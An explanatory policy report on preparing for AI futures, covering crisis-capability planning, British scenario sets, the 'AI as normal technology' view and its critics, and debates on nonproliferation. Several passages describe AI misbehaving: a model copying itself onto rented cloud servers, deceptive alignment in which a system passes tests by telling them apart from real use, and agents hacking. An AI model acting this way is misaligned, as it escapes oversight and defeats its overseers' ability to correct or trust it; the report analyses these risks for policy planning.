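One proposal is to start with what a government must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. The proposal builds on the general principle of robust decision making, described in the previous section, and adds a systematic way to turn AI scenarios into a list of things a government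 should be able to do.

The team first collected just under 30 crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. To avoid a lopsided list, they looked for variety rather than likelihood within each class, using three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list.

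The team then drew up 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the crisis creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do.

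Governments with different priorities can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Mengesha and colleagues tried five, each of which counts the scenarios in which a capability passes a test:

- *No-regret*: it helps at least partly and does no severe harm. This is looser than the usual meaning of a no-regret policy, because the capability need not help in every scenario.
- *Decisive only*: it changes the course of the crisis, again without severe harm.
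- *Do no harm*: it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort.
- *No substitute*: it helps at least partly and the response would fail without it.
- *Worst case*: it passes the previous test in a scenario that threatens human survival.

So far the team has run only a small pilot, in which its own members rated 13 of the 65 capabilities once or twice each. Most of the rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start work on those capabilities before deciding how much risk it was willing to accept.

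This agreement is weak evidence, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative. The rules agree partly because four of the five accept any capability that is at least partly effective. The decisive-only rule sets a higher standard and gave a different order. Mobilising institutions passed in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use passed in 32 percent, the highest share under that rule.

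Another tentative result is that a government could build most of the 13 capabilities and still fail in some loss-of-control scenarios, where 12 of them were indispensable. Governments seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises, where they can draw on existing institutions. Based on the pilot, the team also recommended two cheap measures: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and checking whether officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

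The method still involves some questions of likelihood. Counting every scenario equally gives more influence to the kinds of crisis the team included most often. Mengesha and colleagues also compared their crises with the five British futures. Every crisis could occur in at least two of the futures, but only about 14 percent were compatible with Slow Burn. Someone who is confident that AI will develop slowly therefore has much less reason to pay for these capabilities. The method also does not specify when to invest in them. To decide that, a government would need triggers like those Sarma and colleagues propose.

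### Futures the scenarios leave out

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Many would be incoherent, but five scenarios are still a small sample.

In 2023 GO-Science left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. It added one, Augmented Growth, in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. Neither British set includes a scenario in which AI stops improving, a possibility the OECD considers plausible. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from outside government, begins with a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment largely stop.

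More importantly, the British scenarios leave out a future in which AI becomes very capable but spreads slowly. In the British table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science assumes that better AI will generally lead to greater use, though it accepts that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect something close to this missing future. The set also has no future in which AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and remains under control, so officials cannot use it to test a plan for very rapid automation separately from a plan for rogue AI.

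### How the slow scenarios have fared

In the OECD's lowest projection for software, progress stalls and AI in mid-2030 can handle tasks that take an expert 4 hours. The best models had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper came out, according to measurements that GO-Science cites from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Hobbs and colleagues had used information only up to October 2025.

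AI may soon outpace the projection for slowing progress. The projection's 2 days appear to be 24-hour days, or 48 hours of work, which is two doublings from 12 hours. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 48 hours in spring 2027, three years ahead of the projection. Recent progress has been faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a February 2026 analysis, estimates that task length is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, though it also expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reports that software forecasts made in mid-January soon looked much too conservative.

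METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to establish exactly when AI passes 48 hours. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much office work. For general computer use, the OECD projected that AI would complete far shorter tasks, 3 minutes long if progress stalls and 3 hours if it slows, and results in software are little help in testing those projections.

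AI progress could still slow down. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid gains until 2027 followed by a plateau, and in Slow Burn the slowdown begins only after 2028. But a slowdown would now start from a higher level of capability. Slow Burn describes AI in 2030 as limited at producing novel insights, yet OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem three months after GO-Science published the scenario. Officials who want to test a plan against slow progress should probably raise the scenario's level of capability first.

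Slow Burn's picture of adoption has proved more accurate. GO-Science reports that about a quarter of firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Adoption may catch up by 2030, but so far AI's capability has grown rapidly while its use has been patchy, a combination missing from the British scenarios.

### Evidence that departments use them

GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies and that there is regular demand for them. Officials from a wide range of departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the 2026 set. The OECD's summary of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which Bengio and colleagues describe three similar courses for AI. None of this shows that the scenarios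 changed a government's decision.

The most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, in an account that GO-Science published. The department adapted the scenarios to look for weaknesses in its strategies and for actions that would work in several futures. It compared how each scenario would affect patients, staff, social care and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

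However, the department assumed AI would be advanced and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That assumption about capability is defensible given the progress of 2026, but all three scenarios also have high adoption. A hospital staffing plan that relied on AI to do much of the paperwork might work in all three but fail if hospitals were slow to install the software or staff did not trust it. The published account contains no example of a policy that the department changed, dropped or adopted because of the exercise.

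## The view that AI is a normal technology

The British scenarios left out a future in which AI becomes very capable but spreads slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Technologies like these changed most people's lives, but over decades, and laws and organisations shaped the result. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

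Narayanan and Kapoor reject both hopeful and fearful views of AI as a kind of new species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI, predict the foreseeable future and advise on how to treat AI. A reader can accept the description but doubt the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and don't try to say what comes after the world they describe, because someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have foreseen computers.

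The social effects of AI can be hard to predict even if it is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not happen. They judge that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 account of what AI would look like in 2026 was eerily accurate in its technical predictions but mostly wrong in its social ones. They conclude that institutions should prepare to react to surprises instead of trying to foresee every harm.

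### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on a distinction between stages of progress. *Methods* are technical advances, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. *Applications* are the products that developers build with them, and *adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Narayanan gives software as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the application. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Much later, each person may have software tailored to them. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but the later stages depend on conditions outside the laboratory.

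AI applications take time to develop because developers often have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because every round put people on the road at risk. In offices, employees know much that is not written down, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading.

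Test scores can hide this gap. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, whereas preparing a legal filing takes judgement. Automating tasks like this would change the profession most, but they are the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

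Adoption is slow where errors can do serious harm. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to be careful. When Narayanan, Kapoor and others compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

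Even without such dangers, organisations have to change before they benefit. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and gave workers more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. They note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of work hours. They don't expect a moment at which much of the economy is automated, because once machines do a task cheaply, it loses much of its economic value and people move to tasks that can't yet be automated.

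The comparison with electricity assumes part of what is in dispute, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, disputes the resemblance because earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does some of the thinking. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, and that a transformation taking decades may still be unlike any before it.

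This objection weakens the analogy more than the mechanisms behind it. A clinical trial takes years because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to wait for the results, even if AI designed the drug. But some past delays arose because people had to work out how to use the technology, as when factory owners found the right layout by trial and error. An AI system that could redesign an insurer's procedures, or help run a new insurer with no old procedures to replace, would shorten that stage. The case for slow change is stronger where the delay comes from law, physical experiments or the need to earn trust than where it comes from a shortage of human skill.

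### Control as a growing part of work

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that people must therefore lose control, because they distinguish capability from *power*, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of their knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more such tool, so they argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI.

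In this view, loss of control happens in two steps. A capable AI system gains great power, and then it uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on the second and try to give AI systems goals that people would endorse. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step and want to limit the power that organisations hand over to AI systems.

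"AI as Normal Technology" argues against requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation and the person would soon approve everything without looking. It favors methods from engineering and computer security. Auditors can test a system before use, monitors can alert a person when it behaves unusually, and a circuit breaker can stop it at a preset limit. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system receives only the access it needs for its task. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay its bills could restrict it to approved suppliers and delay large payments for a day so that an employee can cancel them.

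Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They see this as a continuation of what happened in factories, where people once did most of the manual labour and now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. Truck drivers already inspect their vehicles, secure loads, keep food cold and deal with customers, and much of this work will be harder to automate than motorway driving.

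"AI as Normal Technology" expects market forces to do most to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, with regulation filling the gaps. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. The paper acknowledges that market forces worked less well for social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies face fewer consequences for it. The same may happen with other AI products whose harms are hard to trace, such as companions or hiring tools. Market forces also did not stop OpenAI's agents from hacking in 2026.

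*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that comparing AI with "people who use AI" fixes the result in advance, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. In chess, for example, a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he argued for years afterward that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception that depends on speed. The critique replies that speed does not explain protein structure prediction, where accuracy rose from about 40 percent to about 90 percent once AI took over. AI later solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which also suggests that the exceptions go well beyond tasks that need speed.

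A supervisor does not have to outperform an AI system to have some control over it. A hospital can limit which drugs a diagnostic program may order, even if the program is better at diagnosis than any of the hospital's doctors. But once doctors can no longer tell good recommendations from bad ones, they can't catch the program's errors and can only limit the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that can test their view of human ability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks doubtful. According to the critique, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and projected that they would match superforecasters by mid-2027. The prediction could still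 hold for teams of forecasters who use software tools. On persuasion, the critique cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in most debates. But people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests, so the experiment does not test the second prediction.

### Catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk

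Narayanan and Kapoor call AI misaligned if it acts against the intent of its developer or user. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk *speculative* if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is.

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, so the 2 percent reflected only what the astronomers did not yet know, and more measurements settled the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, no measurement can settle the question now, because the outcome depends largely on events that have not happened yet.

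Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment could be zero because the arguments for it depend on doubtful assumptions. In one thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that no organisation would give such a system that much power, because a system is only trusted with important decisions after it has behaved sensibly in less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would then switch it off.

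A more serious worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Ordinary institutional checks, such as financial controls, also provide protection.

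*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the danger from AI resembles nuclear war more than an asteroid, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI. The danger probably has elements of both. Researchers may be able to establish whether a training method produces deceptive models, but they can't know in advance whether a company in a hurry will ignore the finding. The argument that systems have to earn trust also depends on good behaviour in a test predicting good behaviour afterwards. If models are becoming better at telling tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, a deceptive system could pass every stage.

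The critique also misreads "speculative" as "unlikely" when it replies that even a small chance of an enormous harm deserves priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that the risk is small, and they refuse to put a number on it. A better reply is that a speculative risk justifies waiting for research only if the research will finish before the danger arrives. If astronomers could not have refined YR4's orbit until 2031, for example, governments would have had to consider preparing a deflection mission based on a 2 percent chance of impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, so they can be more relaxed about timing than people who expect an intelligence explosion.

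Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, other harms are much more important than rogue AI. These include discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, a weaker free press and mass surveillance. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and rapid, disorderly urban growth, though no machine had goals of its own.

### Policies for people who disagree

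Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers' attempts to compromise between the two camps will often fail, because some defences against superintelligence make ordinary risks worse. Someone who fears superintelligence may want only a few companies to have powerful AI, so that governments can watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what terrorists, governments and companies will do with AI, and about the inequality that follows when a few companies control it, so they want access to be widespread. A compromise such as a moderately strict licensing scheme could drive small competitors out of the market while leaving enough unlicensed developers to build something dangerous.

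They also reject cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of catastrophe because, as they argued in their earlier essay on existential risk, neither past cases nor a precise model can supply that probability. The other parts of the calculation are just as uncertain. Nobody knows how much benefit society would lose by restricting AI, or whether restrictions would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. People also differ in how much weight they give future generations.

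Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of political philosophy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom, but funding better defences does not. They think this objection explains much of the opposition to a Californian AI safety bill in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who found the justification for the bill unconvincing.

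The principle can also support restrictions. A person who believes that a new model could cause a pandemic might reasonably refuse to accept that danger for the sake of a developer's freedom. Governments also restrict many activities, such as building on land that may flood, on the basis of disputed forecasts. The principle shows that a restriction needs a justification, but not how widely people must agree with that justification.

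From these arguments Narayanan and Kapoor derive two requirements. A policy should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, and it should be helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. The second resembles the idea of a robust policy, though it is stricter, because a robust policy may do some harm in some futures. They then divide measures for resilience into four groups:

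- *Protecting society in general*: strengthening the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- *Building the capacity to respond*: research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- *Defences that help in any future*: early warning systems, help for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
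- *Measures that help if AI is normal*: competition between developers, including through open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups no-regret policies and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can support them. They later issued a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, who expect an intelligence explosion. But people who agree on these policies in principle may still disagree about how to divide a budget. Public understanding of AI takes years to build, so someone who expects upheaval by 2029 may support a programme to improve it but want most of the money to go to something faster.

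The fourth group fails the second requirement because its measures could, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and to be ready to change course.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies include export controls on computer chips, licences for powerful models, and bans on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor first object that such policies will not work for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments can monitor a few giant data centres, but as training costs keep falling, they would have to monitor more and more computers to achieve the same effect.

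"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create new dangers. If most products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everyone who uses it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that counts on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands may also be unprepared when a model leaks. Researchers outside the permitted companies would lack the access they need for some kinds of safety research.

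"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates a further weakness of model-level control with the example of phishing. An attacker may use AI to collect public information about a company's employees, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Each task also has legitimate uses, and the model writing the email has no way to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. A developer could give the model access to users' personal data to help it detect malicious requests. But that would create a new target for thieves and give the model more power, which is what people worried about superintelligence want to avoid. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training avoid this problem because they work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

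Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Because information about these weapons is already online, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which would protect people whether or not terrorists use AI. The critique objects that AI could let far more people design and make a pathogen. The same defences would still help, but they would then have to withstand many more attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

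Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, provides some evidence on both sides. Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy, concluded that the restriction could only delay the spread of such capabilities. Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, and at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. But the selected organisations with access could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable, so nonproliferation used in this way supports resilience.

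Nonproliferation and resilience may also compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from attackers could divert resources from repairing vulnerable systems, while concentrating power in a few companies and government agencies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and they find it easier to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large. If they keep putting it off, they may have to resort to nonproliferation. This reluctance is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal, because a government that builds defences too slowly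 may end up with widespread access to AI and little protection.

The most serious objection is that nobody can reverse an open release. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no one can control the further spread of an open-weight model, so a promise to change course applies only to future models. In the newsletter *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI will gain abilities nobody anticipated, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. He was responding to advances in cryptography, after which American security agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid change to new forms of encryption.

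Delaying the release of an AI model prevents less harm if someone else is likely to release a similar one anyway. Suppose society loses 2 points of benefit from a one-year delay, the model has a probability *p* of being dangerous enough to cause 50 points of harm, and research during that year would reveal the danger in time to prevent it. If nobody else can release an equivalent model, delay avoids an expected harm of 50*p* and is worthwhile when *p* is above 4 percent. If there is a 75 percent chance that someone else will release one during the year and cause the same harm, delay avoids only 12.5*p* and is worthwhile when *p* is above 16 percent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation is infeasible, the case for delay is therefore weaker but still exists, and it is strongest for models well ahead of their competitors.

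### STABL and the call for institutional change

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places STABL on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take *bottlenecks*, the organisational, legal and social obstacles between what AI can do and its effects.

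People who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in capability as the main way to keep society safe. People who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and want AI to fit around them are at the bottom right. STABL belongs at the top right, with those who take both seriously.

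In medicine, for example, a technological optimist may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone at the bottom right will answer that new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether they have to take so long, and whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, which they see as protecting the status quo for its own sake.

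In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience". In 2025, they had written that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The two statements are compatible, because a society might keep control of AI with familiar methods and still have to rebuild its universities, courts and drug regulators. The 2025 essay also called for stronger safety nets and warned of overcautious bureaucracy. But it treated existing institutions mainly as a source of protection, and by 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also said these institutions needed serious reform.

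Their position on an intelligence explosion has changed more. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He was not very worried about that possibility, and still denied that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. STABL nevertheless intends to measure progress towards self-improvement as an early warning, and its first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Such measurements make the view easier to test than it was in 2025, though STABL's founders have not said what result would lead them to abandon it.

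The call for reform also creates a difficulty for the original 2025 argument, in which slow testing, regulation and cautious organisations were among the reasons to expect that society would have time to notice and correct mistakes. A regulator that approves drugs in two years instead of eight will save lives if the new tests are as reliable as the old ones, but it will have less time to find out if they aren't. STABL's founders will have to distinguish bottlenecks that only cause delay from those that also catch errors, and many, like clinical trials, do both.

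## Two other sceptical views: welcome fast change, or reject the hype

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and expect it to change society slowly. Others also doubt there will be a catastrophe but agree with them on little else. The economist Tyler Cowen and the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, welcome the upheaval they expect from AI and oppose slowing it down. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think technology companies talk of a great transformation because they profit from the idea. A government that dismisses the risk of human extinction therefore still doesn't know whether to prepare for the end of paid work or for widespread overpriced software.

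### Cowen's argument from unpredictability

Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* in 2023 that most living Americans have known only a world in which their country was dominant and technology never changed radically. He expected AI to end this technological stability and thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. His main comparison is with the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also links the press to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw any of this, and Cowen thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

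Cowen concludes that the right response to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism". He reasons that every specific account of the distant future is unlikely, including those that end in extinction, so none deserves special attention. He also suspects that arguing about AI for long enough biases people towards pessimism, because the destruction of a society can be described in one sentence, while nobody can describe in advance how a new one would fit together. He still supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

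Cowen argues that uncertainty about where AI will lead is not a reason to stop. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if nobody knew whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long quiet period is ending with or without AI. If upheaval is coming anyway, he thinks a society should at least gain something from it, such as cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, he warned again that America's enemies would not slow down even if its own government did.

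Cowen wants society to adjust as it goes, with little central direction. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he objected that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of an uncertain risk. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) quotes a summary of a keynote in which Cowen predicts radical changes in jobs and status but no mass unemployment. He expects people to find new work running experiments and gathering data for AI, and human bottlenecks to limit annual growth to about 2.5 percent, up from 2 percent. An economy growing at 2.5 percent doubles in 28 years instead of 35, which would help governments with their debts. But Cowen wrote in 2023 that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, and that applies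 to his own forecast.

### Whether ignorance favours going ahead

Catastrophe can be fairly likely even if every specific story about it is unlikely. If the next century could go in a hundred equally likely ways, each has only a 1 percent chance, but if ten of them end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. Cowen could fairly reply that nobody knows how to list the possibilities or how many would end badly, but that would make the probability unknown rather than low.

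Some of the predictions in dispute are also about the near future. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* notes that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Similarly, a researcher can test whether a model obeys its operators without predicting what the twenty-second century will be like.

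Suppose, though, that the ignorance is complete. Going ahead will turn out either 10 points better or 10 points worse than holding back, and nobody has a reason to think either result more likely. If we treat the two as equally likely, the expected gain from going ahead is zero, so there is no reason to prefer either course. Now suppose that a delay loses 1 point but lets researchers find out which result is coming. Society would then go ahead only in the good case, so the expected value of delaying is 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4 points. The delay wastes a point if the researchers learn nothing, or if a rival goes ahead in the meantime and everyone has to live with the result.

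Cowen's conclusion therefore depends on what rivals will do and how much people can learn by waiting. He may be right about both, since people often learn about a technology mainly by using it, and the United States and China are rivals. But his claims are forecasts about AI and politics, and a planner should examine them like any other forecasts.

Cowen does have one piece of evidence that favours one side, because he thinks fire and printing both did more good than harm. This is some reason for optimism about new technologies in general. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to list a technology that had wiped out humanity. Cowen's answer about the plane shows only that doing nothing is unsafe. A government can also go ahead with most uses of AI and hold back a few.

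Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that most of their investment advice to him has been to buy, for example, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or options that pay off only if the whole stock market rises sharply. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and think this might lead to extinction, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Share prices can therefore reflect how much investors expect from AI, but they are weak evidence of whether Cowen or his opponents are right about the danger.

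### Full automation and the founders of Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025. According to the launch statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, the company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that will enable AI to take over all the work in the economy. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor for the move. The founders have a financial stake in the future they predict, and two of their essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

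In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever anyone decides. Inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Governments have restrained nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but many countries still built nuclear weapons, which have none.

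The founders also see no good substitute for AI that replaces workers. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without employing anyone. They conclude that firms and countries that use technology only to assist their workers will fall behind.

Human cloning is an awkward case for this theory, because people could probably have developed it and have not. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, and that only one generation has had the chance to develop it. But they could describe any technology people refuse as merely delayed, so it is hard to see what would count against their theory. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and argues that societies can choose to develop some technologies before others. For a planner, it matters more that even Barnett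 and colleagues think governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A ten-year delay would give a country time to redesign its taxes and pensions, even if the technology still arrived.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Barnett et al. object that this theory makes no testable predictions about current models. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it is only pretending to be friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone.

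The founders expect companies to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and correcting the faults that appear. They compare the AI systems of the coming years to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world. They think people will be able to observe and fix problems while systems have this intermediate amount of power.

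The charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. One theory is that AI will behave tolerably until it is very powerful and then kill people, and another is that it will behave tolerably and then make people rich. Both make the same predictions about every system built so far, so good behaviour today cannot show which is right. A theory that is hard to test may still be true, so a planner who accepts the objection has a reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but not to set the risk at zero. The founders' own view does imply a testable prediction, that developers will find and repair faults faster than AI systems gain power.

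In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) rely on growth, private savings and ordinary politics to support people after full automation. They accept that wages will collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but expect most people to be far better off, living on investments and government payments. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. Social spending in developed countries has grown from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent, and they expect it to keep growing. They calculate that if automation raised output tenfold and American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year.

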